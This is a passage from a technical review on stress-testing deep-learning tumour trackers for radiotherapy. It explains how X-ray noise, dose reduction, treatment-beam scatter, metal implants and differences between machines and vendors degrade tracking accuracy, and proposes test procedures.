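Continuous tracking takes many X-ray images, and each exposes healthy tissue to radiation without treating the tumour. The imagers at Yamaguchi University Hospital, which supplied the images for Yan and colleagues, take 30 images a second from each of two directions, so five minutes of uninterrupted imaging would mean 18,000 exposures. Hospitals have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, but a smaller dose per image makes each image noisier. A noise test measures how far the dose can fall before the tracker fails.

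### Quantum noise and electronic noise

Quantum noise comes from the X-rays themselves. An X-ray source emits photons at random, so the number reaching a given pixel varies from image to image even when nothing moves. If the average is N, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The noise, measured as an SD, is therefore √N, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

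SNR = N / √N = √N

At a fixed tube voltage, the photon count N is proportional to the dose. A quarter of the dose gives N/4 photons and an SNR of √(N/4) = √N / 2, half the original value.

Electronic noise arises in the detector's circuits as they read out the signal. Its SD, σₑ, does not depend on the dose. The variances of independent noise sources add up, so the full expression is

SNR = N / √(N + σₑ²)

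where σₑ is in photons. The following figures, invented for illustration, use σₑ = 20. The bright pixel lies behind open lung and receives 10,000 photons at full dose, while the dark pixel lies behind dense tissue and receives 400.

| Dose | Bright pixel, quantum noise only | Bright pixel, both kinds | Dark pixel, quantum noise only | Dark pixel, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 98 | 20 | 14 |
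| One quarter | 50 | 46 | 10 | 4.5 |
| One sixteenth | 25 | 20 | 5 | 1.2 |

The rule that quartering the dose halves the SNR holds well for the bright pixel. In the dark pixel, the SNR falls to less than a third, because electronic noise dominates when few photons arrive. Tumours behind the liver or spine, and a prostate viewed from the side, lie in such dark regions.

Tumour size also affects the SNR, because a network can combine the pixels across a tumour. If their noise is independent, averaging K pixels improves the SNR by √K. A tumour 3 cm across covers nine times the area of a 1 cm tumour, so averaging improves its SNR three times as much at the same dose.

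A hospital can also reduce the dose by taking fewer images. Ten images a second at a quarter of the dose expose the patient to as much radiation as 2.5 images a second at full dose. But a tumour moving at 20 mm per second travels 2 mm between images at the higher rate and 8 mm at the lower rate. Testers should therefore report the imaging rate together with the dose per image.

### Simulating a low-dose image

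Testers can rarely X-ray a patient again just to get a noisier image, but they can compute one from a normal-dose image. Let S be a pixel's average signal at normal dose and k the rate at which quantum variance rises with the signal. With σₑ now in the same units as S, the pixel's variance is kS + σₑ².

At a fraction a of the dose, the average signal is aS and the variance is akS + σₑ². Dividing the image by a restores the original brightness and divides the variance by a², which gives kS/a + σₑ²/a². The normal image already contains a variance of kS + σₑ², so the tester has to add the difference:

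added variance = kS(1/a − 1) + σₑ²(1/a² − 1)

For the dark pixel at a quarter of the dose, with k = 1, the added variance is 400 × 3 + 400 × 15 = 7,200. Electronic noise accounts for 6,000 of that. A simulation that left out this part would give an SNR of 8.9 instead of 4.5, making the test much easier than intended.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Start from the detector's raw images, in which the signal is proportional to the number of photons, and subtract the signal that the detector records without X-rays.
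2. Take repeated images of a motionless object at several doses and plot the variance of the pixels against their mean. The slope is k and the intercept is σₑ².
3. Subtract the average image from each single image and calculate the noise power spectrum, which describes how much of the noise is fine grain and how much is coarse blotches.
4. Generate an independent random value for every pixel, filter this map to match the spectrum of the quantum noise, and rescale it to a variance of 1.
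5. Multiply the map by √(kS(1/a − 1)), using a lightly smoothed copy of the image for S, and add the result to the image.
6. Add a second random map for the electronic noise, with an SD of σₑ√(1/a² − 1). This map usually needs no blurring, because electronic noise arises after the light has spread.
7. Apply the clinic's usual brightness and contrast processing, and compare some of the results with real low-dose images of a phantom.

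The filter in step 4 is necessary because most detectors convert X-rays into visible light, some of which spreads to neighbouring pixels and blurs both the quantum noise and the anatomy. The anatomy in a real image is already blurred, so the tester filters only the added noise. In a DRR, the tester has to blur the anatomy as well.

Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, checked a simulation of this kind against real scans. Their network classified CT slices into four body regions, with an average F1 score of 99.7% on test data. They scanned a human-sized phantom 20 times at a low exposure of 25 mAs and measured the noise spectrum separately in small patches, because CT noise varies across the image. They generated 1,000 noise patterns at each exposure level and scaled the noise by √(25/mAs). This scaling omits electronic noise, so it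 suits exposures at which quantum noise dominates.

For the comparison, they scanned one slice from each part of the body 150 times at each of two exposures. The real scans agreed with the simulation. At 25 mAs, noise changed the network's output in 57.3% of the chest images and none of the abdominal images. They scanned only one slice per body part, so these percentages describe those slices and not chests or abdomens in general.

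Peng and colleagues also trained the same network 100 times with identical data and settings, so that only the randomness of training differed. At 25 mAs, 14 of the 100 networks were sensitive to noise to some degree. Patient-specific trackers use a newly trained network for each patient, and a noise test on one network is limited evidence about the next. Preparing each network should therefore include a short noise test.

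### Gaussian noise on a finished image

A common shortcut is to add Gaussian noise to a finished image, with the same SD in every pixel. This is a different test from reducing the dose, and it is often misleading. X-ray images usually undergo a logarithmic conversion, after which quantum noise has an SD of about √(k/S), so a region that receives a tenth of the photons is about three times as noisy. Uniform noise that matches the average level is therefore too weak behind the spine or liver, where tracking is hardest, and too strong in open lung.

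Independent noise is also easy to reduce. If software shrinks an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels across, each new pixel averages 16 old ones and the SD of independent noise falls to a quarter. Averaging reduces blotchy noise less, and a blotch can look like a small tumour. Many developers also add Gaussian noise to their training images, so the network may already have learned to handle it.

Yan and colleagues measured how uneven real noise can be. They took 1,800 images of a motionless block of gelatin and subtracted their average from each. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the mean deviation was about 2.7 in the centre and 7.2 near the right edge. Noise increased with brightness over much of the scale, then dropped sharply in bright pixels, probably because values above 255 were cut off. The formula for added variance therefore does not apply to finished images like these.

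On a newer version of the same imaging system, the noise level hardly varied across the image. Yan and colleagues conclude that their noise model needs calibrating for each device.

### Blur and lag

Blur lowers the contrast of small structures and softens the tumour's edge. Symmetrical blur leaves the tumour's true centre in place, so testers can apply it to recorded images. Movement during the exposure adds blur in one direction. A tumour moving at 20 mm per second travels 0.08 mm during a 4-millisecond pulse but 2 mm during a 100-millisecond exposure.

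Lag is the part of the signal that remains from earlier images. Li and colleagues attribute it to electrons trapped in the detector and to afterglow in the layer that converts X-rays into light. They cite a measurement in which the residual signal took up to 5 seconds to fall below the level of the darkest parts of the image. The current image may therefore contain a faint copy of the tumour at an earlier position. A tester can mix a known percentage of the previous image into the current one and check whether the tracker's estimated position shifts backwards along the tumour's path.

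Noise reduction can cause the same error. Averaging the current image with the three before it halves the noise, but at ten images a second the result lags by 150 milliseconds. For a tumour moving at 20 mm per second, that is an error of 3 mm. A test on still images would show the reduction in noise but not the lag.

### One network for two views

A second X-ray direction may help a network cope with noise. Komatsu, Terunuma and colleagues (2023, *Proceedings to the 61st Annual Conference of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group*) tested this with patient-specific networks trained on DRRs. Their earlier method used a separate network for each of two images taken at right angles, while the new network received both images together. The team added artificial noise of increasing strength to real patient images.

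The separate networks failed to track the tumour as the noise increased, while the network given both images continued to follow the tumour's outline. Both methods use the same pair of images, so the improvement did not require a higher imaging dose.

Komatsu and colleagues argue that a pair of images contains twice as much information as one. Averaging two independent estimates of the head–foot position would reduce random error by a factor of √2, roughly as much as doubling the dose. The combined network also avoided a complete breakdown, which suggests a benefit beyond averaging. The tumour must appear at matching heights in both images, so the network can reject a noisy blotch that has no counterpart in the other view.

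The abstract does not report the doses, the errors in millimetres or the number of patients, or describe the injected noise. The result therefore supports using two views but cannot be used to set a minimum dose. Terunuma and colleagues, from the same group, had earlier compared networks trained with and without injected noise. It would be useful to know whether both networks in the newer comparison were trained with noise, since this could affect the size of the benefit.

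The 2024 lung study by Wang and colleagues used one network to outline the tumour in each of two perpendicular images and a second to combine the outlines into a three-dimensional position. At a high noise setting (S² = 25), errors stayed within 1 mm and the tracking success rate was mostly 100%. However, the test images were digitally reconstructed radiographs (DRRs), the noise setting does not correspond to a stated dose, and the study did not include a single-view version for comparison.

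A combined network could also let a fault in one image spoil the estimate for both, so testers should add noise to each view separately as well as to both together. Most linacs have only one kV imager and cannot take two views at once, so results from two-view systems do not apply to them.

### The Yamaguchi lung tracker

Yan and colleagues used their noise measurements to make DRRs look like real images. Their software generates Gaussian noise at randomly chosen pixels. Both the chance that a pixel is chosen and the SD of its noise depend on the pixel's brightness and its distance from the beam's centre. The software blurs this noise, adds it to the DRR, adds a second, unblurred layer, and clips the result to the range 0 to 255. Random changes to the beam's centre and the noise level make the examples more varied.

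A network called Restormer then learned to turn the degraded images back into clean DRRs. During tracking, it cleans each real image before a second network, DUCK-Net, outlines the tumour.

The test used 100 image sequences, which the study calls treatment fields, from seven patients. The sequences form 50 pairs, each taken from two directions at once. Implanted markers provided the reference position.

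| Cleaning step | Median 3D error | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 mm | 101.8 ms |
| Trained with plain Gaussian noise | 1.64 mm | – |
| Trained with the measured noise model | 1.53 mm | 179.8 ms |

Cleaning based on Gaussian noise did not help. Cleaning based on the realistic noise model reduced the error by only 0.09 mm and increased the processing time by 77%. Yan and colleagues think the benefit was small because DUCK-Net had already trained with random noise and blur, and they consider it reasonable to leave out the cleaning step. With only seven patients, a difference of 0.09 mm is weak evidence of a benefit.

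The median of 1.53 mm also leaves out part of the error. Before comparing the two paths, the team shifted the tumour's average position in each sequence to match the marker's. They had to do this because the marker and the tumour are in different places, but the shift also removes any constant bias in the tracker, which is the kind of error that needs the most margin. The team also smoothed the path with a filter that uses later images as well as earlier ones, which a live tracker could not do. The results exclude three of the original ten patients because the liver obscured their tumours too much for this method.

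The analysis of failures is more useful for designing stress tests than the median. Yan and colleagues traced large errors to several conditions:

- In one sequence, brightness and contrast changed abruptly for about four images, probably because of the treatment beam and its scattered radiation.
- At the end of a deep breath in, some tumours moved in front of or behind the liver and their edges disappeared.
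- The expanded lung also lowered the contrast of the whole image at that moment. Together with the overlap, this caused large errors in six sequences.
- Severe noise combined with low contrast left too little detail for the cleaning network to restore.

Most of these failures involve noise or contrast together with the tumour's position. A test that adds noise only to images taken after breathing out could miss them. The tester should test each noise level at several points in the breathing cycle, including full inhalation.

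The noisiest real images often have no reliable reference position, which further limits their use as test material. *Deep learning‐based CNN method for fiducial marker detection in kilovoltage X‐ray images* left out images in which a person could not find the markers, and acknowledges that this underrepresents difficult side views. Adding noise to a clear image gives a noisy test image with a reliable reference position.

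### Building severity levels

*Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model* (Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test different kinds of image damage at graded severities. The study tested a network that outlines head and neck tumours on PET and CT scans. PET shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The researchers applied six kinds of change at three severity levels, to the PET and the CT separately, which gave 36 altered versions of each patient's scans. They then compared the Dice score of each version with the same patient's score on the unaltered scans.

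Blur, ghosting (faint repeated copies of the anatomy) and motion lowered the median Dice score by less than 0.05. The most harmful changes were spike noise, which covers the image with stripes, and a bias field, which makes brightness vary gradually across it. They affected lymph nodes more than primary tumours and sometimes erased the whole outline.

Two cancer doctors also rated the outlines. They judged 73.4% of lymph node outlines usable on normal scans but only 27.9% on scans with the three most harmful changes. For primary tumours, the figures were 79.7% and 77.8%. The altered scans came from 18 patients and the normal ones from 32 others, so the comparison is not paired. Motion was one of the three changes, although it had little effect on the median score. A median can easily miss failures that occur in only some scans, and in some PET scans severe motion created false bright spots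 that looked like diseased lymph nodes.

The ranking of these changes should not be applied to trackers. In TorchIO, the software library that produced the changes, spike noise, bias field and ghosting are designed to imitate faults in MRI scanners, not in PET or CT. The network was also trained with smoothing and Gaussian noise on the CT, which may explain some of its resistance to blur. And any ranking depends on how strong the tester makes each change, since no common scale exists for comparing blur with brightness drift.

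Some of the failures have counterparts in tracking. Brightness can drift across a kV image if the beam is off-centre, as it was in the gelatin images from Yamaguchi. Schanne and colleagues also found that severe damage could break an outline into separate pieces. The prostate tracker of Mylonas and colleagues keeps only the largest region, so if noise cut a circular outline 3 cm wide in half, the reported centre would shift by about 6 mm.

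For a tracker, the severity levels can be actual doses, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the normal dose per image. The dose at which the tracker fails then corresponds directly to an exposure setting. Where quantum noise dominates, each halving of the dose raises the relative noise by about 41%. At each level, the tester should apply many noise patterns to the same base image, because a single pattern may happen to help or harm the tracker. The mean difference between the resulting estimates and the estimate from the unaltered image measures the bias that noise introduces, and the SD of the estimates measures the jitter.

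## Scattered radiation and implanted hardware

Scattered radiation shifts each pixel away from its correct value, whereas noise makes the pixel fluctuate around that value. Scattered photons have bounced off atoms in the body and reach the detector from the wrong direction. They carry almost no information about the tissue in front of the pixel they hit, and they add a smooth haze to the image. Metal implants make the haze more harmful because very little direct radiation gets through them. Metal also degrades the planning CT, which supplies the training images for many trackers.

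### How scatter lowers contrast

Let P be the direct, or primary, signal in a pixel beside the tumour. The tumour absorbs a further fraction c, so the primary signal behind it is P(1 − c), and the contrast is

(P − P(1 − c)) / P = c

Scatter adds nearly the same signal S to both pixels. The difference between them is still cP, but the background rises to P + S:

contrast = cP / (P + S) = c / (1 + R)

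R is the scatter-to-primary ratio, S/P. With a ratio of 2, a third of the contrast is left.

Scattered photons arrive at random, so they add noise as well as brightness. If quantum noise dominates, its standard deviation is √(P + S), where P and S are the mean numbers of primary and scattered photons detected. Scatter then reduces the contrast-to-noise ratio by a factor of √(1 + R), where R = S/P.

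| Scatter-to-primary ratio | Contrast left | Contrast-to-noise ratio left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 20% | 45% |
| 8 | 11% | 33% |

Software that can estimate the scatter signal S can subtract it, which restores the contrast but leaves the noise. The ratio of scatter to primary radiation is high behind the spine, where little primary radiation gets through, and low behind open lung, so one brightness correction for the whole image is not enough.

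Scatter from the imaging beam is proportional to the imaging dose, so raising the dose does not change the scatter-to-primary ratio, R. When R is 2, matching the contrast-to-noise ratio of a scatter-free image would take three times the dose. Scatter from the treatment beam does not depend on the imaging dose, so raising the imaging dose lowers R for that scatter.

### Scatter from the treatment beam

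While the treatment beam is on, some of its megavoltage photons scatter out of the patient and onto the kV detector. Images taken before treatment, such as the set-up images Mylonas and colleagues used, are unaffected by this scatter.

Iramina, Nakamura and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification and correction of the scattered X-rays from a megavoltage photon beam*, measured treatment-beam scatter on its own. They irradiated a block of water-equivalent plastic on a TrueBeam linac and recorded images with the kV source off. Their reference was a 6 MV beam measuring 10 by 10 cm at 400 monitor units (MU, the linac's measure of beam output) per minute, with the detector 70 cm from the isocentre. They then changed one setting at a time:

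- A field of 5 by 5 cm produced 0.29 times as much scatter as the reference field, and a field of 20 by 20 cm produced 4.16 times as much.
- Scatter rose in proportion to the dose rate.
- Moving the detector from 70 to 50 cm from the isocentre raised scatter by a factor of 1.81.
- As the gantry turned around the block, scatter varied between 0.90 and 1.40 times the reference value. Around a cylinder it never exceeded 1.05, so the shape of the body probably explains much of the variation.
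- Removing the flattening filter, a metal cone that evens out the beam, raised scatter by 20%.

Iramina and colleagues multiply these factors to estimate scatter for other settings. By this method, an unfiltered 5 by 5 cm field at 1,400 MU per minute, with the detector at 50 cm, produces 0.29 × 1.20 × 3.5 × 1.81 ≈ 2.2 times the reference scatter. A small field therefore does not guarantee a clean image, because small-field treatments often use high dose rates.

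Machines with two imagers have a further source of scatter, because each detector can also pick up radiation from the other X-ray tube. *Direct measurement and correction of both megavoltage and kilovoltage scattered x‐rays* describes how to measure and correct this kilovoltage scatter, as well as megavoltage scatter, on the Vero.

### Tracking with the beam off and on

Kaur, Luce and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of scattered megavoltage x‐rays on markerless tumor tracking*, tested how much this scatter affects RapidTrack, Varian's markerless template-matching tracker. They moved spherical targets through 30 mm in a chest phantom and took the same series of images with the treatment beam off and on.

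The test used dual-energy imaging, which combines an image taken at 60 kilovolts with one taken at 120 to remove bone from the picture. The treatment beam ran at 1,400 MU per minute, its highest rate, to create a worst case. An image counted as a success if the tracking error was below 2 mm.

| Images of the 10 mm target | Successes | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Beam off | 98.7% | 0.53 mm |
| Beam on, 2 × 2 cm field | 86.5% | 2.05 mm |
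| Beam on, 6 × 6 cm field | 69.4% | 4.04 mm |
| Beam on, 2 × 2 cm field, filtered | 96.9% | 0.89 mm |
| Beam on, 6 × 6 cm field, filtered | 93.4% | 1.37 mm |

With the 15 mm target, the success rate fell from 100% to 77.7% at the largest field size. The mean errors understate how badly the tracker failed when the software matched its template to the wrong place. If the error was about 0.5 mm in the successful images of the smaller target in the 6 by 6 cm field, it must have averaged about 12 mm in the failed ones.

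Scatter from the treatment beam appeared in these images as horizontal stripes. The beam fires in pulses, 360 a second in this test, while the detector takes 16 milliseconds to read out its rows, so some rows collect more pulses than others. The damage was worst at 60 kilovolts, where less of the imaging beam gets through the body. The treatment beam added about the same signal to this weaker image as to the one taken at a higher voltage, but in the weaker image it wiped out much of the structure, even with a field of only 3 by 3 cm.

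The filter in the last two rows of the table removes stripes by separating out horizontal patterns. Kaur and colleagues chose its settings by eye on images from the same experiment and applied it retrospectively, so its benefit in live use may be smaller. They also note that a 10 mm tumour would usually receive a field of 3 to 4 cm, with less severe scatter than in the worst case. A neural network could be more or less sensitive to stripes than template matching, but DRRs do not contain stripes unless the developer adds them.

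Zhou and colleagues tested a neural network with the treatment beam on. They trained it on DRRs computed without scatter, and they name scatter from the treatment beam as one likely cause of its errors. They had no beam-off images for comparison, so how much the scatter contributed is unknown.

### Detecting markers through scatter

Wallace, Ng and colleagues (2015), in *Determining appropriate imaging parameters for kilovoltage intrafraction monitoring*, studied scatter in pelvic phantoms. Their software still found the markers when the kV signal was 0.16 times as strong as the treatment-beam scatter. At that ratio, about 14% of the contrast is left. That is enough for a gold marker, which blocks nearly all of the imaging beam, but a tumour that differs from its surroundings by 5% would be left with a contrast of 0.7%. Finding markers is therefore weak evidence that a markerless tracker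 would work on the same images.

Scatter on the detector depended on the patient's thickness and the number of images per second. At lower imaging rates, the detector collects more treatment-beam scatter per image because the time between images is longer. A hospital that takes fewer images at a higher dose each may therefore gain less contrast than it expects.

Ten images a second at an exposure of 1 mAs were adequate for patients up to 40 cm across. The SPARK trial (Keall, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017, *Stereotactic prostate adaptive radiotherapy utilising kilovoltage intrafraction monitoring*) excluded men wider than that. Mylonas and colleagues drew their 16 patients with masked markers from SPARK, so the results from those 16 do not cover the largest men.

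In *Automated marker tracking using noisy X-ray images degraded by the treatment beam* (Wisotzky, Fast and colleagues, 2015), the success rate of tracking depended strongly on the gantry angle as well as the imaging dose. The study used template matching to find one or three small transponders in the tumour of a lung phantom. The team had earlier mounted the detector directly under the treatment head, where the treatment beam passed through it. Moving the detector and X-ray tube for this study improved the contrast-to-noise ratio by 40% to 72%.

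Both effects fit the contrast formula. A higher imaging dose raises P while treatment-beam scatter stays the same, and the gantry angle changes how much tissue the imaging beam crosses. Wisotzky and colleagues also added a training phase before the beam came on and a speed limit to reject implausible jumps. Their layout is unusual, so the exact doses and angles would not apply to an ordinary linac.

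*Deep learning‐based CNN method for fiducial marker detection in kilovoltage X‐ray images*, a 2026 liver study that tested a neural network on patients' images, reports that outliers occurred mostly while the treatment beam was on. The test set left out the images with the worst scatter.

Hospitals can reduce scatter before the image reaches the tracker. Mylonas and colleagues point to triggered imaging, in which the linac pauses the treatment beam before each image. This removes treatment-beam scatter, but frequent pauses lengthen the treatment. A grid in front of the detector can also help by blocking photons that arrive at an angle. In *Concurrent kilovoltage CBCT imaging and megavoltage beam delivery* (2022), a 3D-printed tungsten grid reduced treatment-beam scatter by a factor of 3 on average. If that scatter were three times as strong as the primary signal, the grid would raise contrast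 from a quarter to a half of its scatter-free value.

### A test for scatter

Iramina and colleagues' method of taking three kinds of image is a good basis for a stress test:

1. Move a phantom along a known path and take images with the treatment beam off.
2. Repeat the path with the treatment beam on.
3. Repeat it with the treatment beam on and the shutters of the kV source closed, which records the scatter alone.
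4. Repeat all three for several field sizes, from 2 by 2 cm up to the largest the hospital uses, at the highest dose rate and through a full circle of gantry angles.
5. Add layers of water-equivalent plastic to imitate larger patients, up to the widest the hospital would treat.

Testers can also add the scatter-only images to set-up images from real patients, for which a reference position exists, to test the tracker with realistic stripes on real anatomy. They must do this before any logarithmic conversion. To vary the severity of the stripes, they should record scatter at several dose rates instead of multiplying one image, because multiplying by four also quadruples the noise, while four times as much real scatter only doubles it.

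For DRRs, the tester can simulate scatter from the imaging beam with Monte Carlo software, store primary and scattered photons in separate images, and combine the images at ratios such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Scatter varies slowly across the image, so the tester can simulate fewer photons and smooth the result. Smoothing also removes random noise, which the tester then has to add back.

Iskender and Bresler (2021), in *Scatter Correction in X-Ray CT by Physics-Inspired Deep Learning*, used Monte Carlo images of phantoms to evaluate two networks that estimate and remove scatter. Both consistently did better than an earlier network. If a clinic uses such a network to correct images before tracking, the network and tracker need testing together, because the correction could also alter the tumour's edge in the image.

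### Two ways in which metal does harm

Metal hides anatomy in the treatment image. At 60 keV, a photon energy typical of a kV beam, a titanium rod 6 mm thick lets through about 13% of the photons. Most of the scatter comes from the surrounding tissue, so it is nearly as strong behind the rod as beside it. A scatter-to-primary ratio of 2 beside the rod therefore becomes about 16 behind it, which leaves about 6% of the contrast there would be without scatter. The metal ball of a hip prosthesis can stop nearly all of the primary beam.

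Metal also degrades the planning CT. The scanner's software reconstructs each slice from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Metal weakens the rays that pass through it and raises their average energy too much for the calculation to handle correctly, so bright and dark streaks spread across the slice. These streaks can distort both the images the network learns from and the positions it learns as correct. The network may also come to rely on streaks that are absent from treatment images.

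The harm depends on the type of hardware and on whether it has changed since the planning CT.

| Hardware | Effect on kV images | Possible change after planning |
|---|---|---|
| Hip prosthesis | Can hide the prostate from the side but not from the front | Metal in the thigh bone moves with the leg |
| Spinal rods and screws | Can cover tumours near the spine at many angles | Surgeons may add them if a vertebra collapses |
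| Pacemaker | The box covers part of the upper chest, and the leads move with the heart | The patient may receive a new one, or the box may shift with the arm |
| Surgical clips | Small and bright, like markers | They may migrate |
| Stents | Cover part of a duct, airway or vessel | Doctors may insert or replace them, or they may slip |

### Evidence on metal

The clearest figures come from software that outlines organs on planning CTs. In a congress report from ESTRO (2025), Joëlle van Aalst of University Medical Centre Groningen describes a network that outlined the oral cavity less accurately in patients with metal artefacts. Its surface Dice score, the share of the outline that matches the doctor's within a small tolerance, was 0.83 without artefacts and 0.78 with them.

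The Groningen team then trained two networks on 730 patients each. In one training set, 44% of the patients had metal artefacts, and in the other none did. The team tested both networks on ten patients with artefacts and ten without.

| Training set | Score without metal | Score with metal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% with metal | 0.84 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| No metal | 0.79 | 0.65 | −0.14 |

Unfamiliarity with metal accounts for much of the larger gap, since training on metal more than halved it. But a gap remained even though metal was common in the training set, probably because streaks destroy information that training cannot recover. With only ten patients in each group, the split between the two causes is a rough estimate.

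A patient-specific tracker resembles the first network if the patient already had the implant at planning, because the tracker's training images then contain the metal. It resembles the second network if a surgeon adds a rod after planning.

The networks' uncertainty helped identify the patients with metal. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.82 for the network trained with metal and 0.89 for the one trained without it. The AUC is the chance that a random case with metal gets a higher uncertainty score than a random case without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

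In an abstract for ESTRO's 2026 congress, Mariia Lapaeva and colleagues in Zurich describe two networks they trained to recognise unfamiliar images among pelvic MRI scans, which other software uses to compute a synthetic CT. They trained the networks on 4,119 normal slices from 36 patients and tested them on 796 slices from 12 patients with hip implants and 807 slices from 8 patients without. The AUC was 0.87 for one network and 0.75 for the other. If one slice were drawn from each test group, even the better network would rank about one pair in eight the wrong way round. These scores do not apply to kV images, because metal looks very different on MRI, where it leaves dark gaps and distortions.

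Studies that locate the spine itself give more reassuring results. Goodall, Tonkin and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages of carbon fibre-reinforced polyetheretherketone over titanium implants in spine SBRT*, 3D-printed spine phantoms with titanium screws, carbon-fibre screws or no screws. They moved the phantoms by known amounts on a robotic couch, and two commercial imaging systems measured the shifts to within 0.3 mm. *Feasibility of postoperative spine stereotactic body radiation therapy* reports a CyberKnife targeting error of 0.71 mm near carbon and titanium implants, with little deterioration in the X-ray images.

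Neither result shows that a network could find a soft tumour behind a rod. Goodall and colleagues used conventional image matching to locate the spine, and the screws were a useful landmark because they moved with it. In the same study, the dose near titanium still differed from the plan by more than 5% when software was not used to reduce the streaks in the planning CT.

Metal can also make a tracker look better than it is. All ten patients in the study by Zhou and colleagues had two to five gold markers implanted in the lung before their planning scan. The markers would have appeared in both the training and the treatment images, and Zhou and colleagues describe no step that removed them. Their networks may have partly followed the markers, which would not help in a patient without them.

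### Patients whom studies leave out

Researchers often exclude patients with implants. *Planning target volume margins for prostate radiotherapy using daily electronic portal imaging* reports a trial that excluded men with a prosthetic hip because the metal would make their markers harder to see. *A Multi-center Prospective Study for Implementation of an MRI-Only Prostate Treatment Planning* also excluded patients with hip prostheses. So did *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*, a recent study of AI outlining for prostate radiotherapy.

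SPARK's published key criteria do not mention hip prostheses, and Mylonas and colleagues give no separate results for men with hip or spinal implants. Even a study that admits such men may include very few. If 6% of patients had a hip replacement, a random sample of 30 would include about two, too few to measure how well a tracker works in them.

There appear to be no published error figures for deep-learning trackers in patients with hip prostheses, spinal rods or pacemakers. Hospitals therefore have no sound basis for assuming that a tracker's average accuracy applies to these patients.

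### Testing with implants

A phantom with removable hardware can separate the harm caused by metal in the training scan from the harm caused by metal in the kV images. The tester scans the phantom with and without the metal, trains one network on each scan, and runs both networks on kV images taken with and without the metal.

| Training scan | Treatment images without metal | Treatment images with metal |
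|---|---|---|
| Without metal | Normal accuracy | Hardware added after planning |
| With metal | Hardware removed after planning | Implant present throughout |

Metal in the treatment image causes the loss of accuracy across the top row, while training on a scan with metal in it causes the loss down the left-hand column. The tester should repeat the bottom row after processing the CT with streak-reduction software, because the software may improve the doctor's outline but change how the metal looks in the DRRs.

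A purely digital test is cheaper but easy to get wrong. If the tester inserts a rod into a finished CT, the DRRs will contain its shadow but no streaks. To create streaks, the tester has to simulate the CT scan itself, with a range of photon energies and realistic noise, and then reconstruct the slices.

Testers can grade severity by the share of the tumour's outline that the hardware covers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%, for carbon fibre, titanium and steel. To simulate hardware that moves after planning, they can shift it by 2, 5, 10 and 20 mm while keeping the tumour in place. They need to report results by gantry angle, as with offsets and rotations.

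One way to handle hardware changes after planning is to use reference images from the day of treatment. Fan, Pham and colleagues (2022) did this for spinal treatments in *Evaluation of a proprietary software application for motion monitoring*. Their software compares each kV image with a projection from a cone-beam CT taken just before the beam comes on, so any new rod would appear in both. In a phantom without rotation, the largest error was 0.44 mm. They did not test the software with implants. A network that takes hours to train could not switch to a same-day scan as easily.

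If metal covers the whole tumour, the tracker should report no position. A tracker that reports one anyway should fail that part of the test, even if the position happens to be close to the true one.

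## Equipment, hospitals and treatment days the model has not seen

Developers usually test a tracker on images from the machines they have access to. A hospital that adopts it may use a linac from another manufacturer, treat different kinds of patients and image each patient on many days. Any of these differences can make the tracker less accurate. Each calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one caused a failure, but the results of many studies cannot show this.

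### What differs between machines

On paper, the kV imagers made by Varian and Elekta look much alike. *An organ and effective dose study of XVI and OBI cone‐beam CT* describes Elekta's detector as a square of 1,024 by 1,024 elements, each 0.4 mm wide. The Varian detector in *An algorithm to extract three‐dimensional motion by marker tracking* is about 40 cm wide and usually produces images 1,024 pixels across, so its pixels are nearly the same size. The images still differ in several ways:

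- The detector is typically 1,500 mm from the X-ray source on Varian machines and 1,536 mm on Elekta machines. Software that used the wrong distance would misplace a tumour 50 mm from the centre by 1.2 mm, even if the network had found it perfectly.
- Beam energies and filters vary. *Commissioning kilovoltage cone‐beam CT beams in a radiation therapy treatment planning system* lists Elekta presets of 100 and 120 kilovolts, with or without a bow-tie filter, which weakens the beam towards its edges. According to *Investigation of the radiation dose from cone‐beam CT for image‐guided radiotherapy*, Varian's chest setting was 110 kilovolts on an older imager and 125 on the TrueBeam, which also has a titanium filter. A more energetic beam lowers the contrast of bone more than that of soft tissue, so rescaling the brightness cannot undo the change.
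- Noise levels differ. In *Evaluation of imaging performance of major image guidance systems*, an older comparison, cone-beam scans from most of Elekta's scanning modes were three to four times as noisy as Varian's.
- Each manufacturer's software corrects, sharpens and compresses images in its own way. Reducing an image from 16 to 8 bits leaves 256 brightness levels out of 65,536, and a faint tumour may then differ from its surroundings by only a few levels.
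- Varian imagers can take up to 15 images a second and Elekta imagers about 5.5, so a moving tumour can travel nearly three times as far between Elekta images.

Machines from the same vendor can differ too. In *Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Motion Compensated 4D-CBCT Reconstruction*, Zhang, Selting and colleagues trained a network to clean up cone-beam scans from a conventional Varian imager and tested it on Varian's newer HyperSight imager. The network reduced the streaks it had learned to remove but handled other kinds of artefact poorly. It does not track tumours, but a tracker's input images could change in the same way when a hospital replaces its linac.

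MRI-linacs differ mainly in the strength of the magnet, measured in tesla (T), and the sequence used, meaning the programmed pattern of radio pulses and magnetic field changes that produces an image. *TrackRAD2025 challenge dataset* describes both for two commercial machines. The 0.35 T MRIdian took 4 or 8 images a second with pixels of 2.4 or 3.5 mm. The 1.5 T Unity took 1.3 to 3.5 images a second in the plane used for tracking, with pixels of 1.0 to 1.7 mm. A 10 mm tumour is therefore three or four pixels wide on the MRIdian and six to ten on the Unity.

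### Telling vendor, hospital and day apart

| Shift | What changes | What a test should keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Detector, beam or magnet, image processing | Patient and outlining |
| Hospital | Kinds of patients, set-up, imaging settings, outlining habits | Machine model |
| Day | One patient's anatomy and position | Patient, machine and outlining |

Differences in how hospitals outline the prostate can look like a fault in the tracker. If doctors at one hospital include more tissue at the top of the prostate than doctors at another, the centre of their outlines will be closer to the head. A tracker trained on the first hospital's outlines would then show a constant error at the second, even if it followed the organ correctly.

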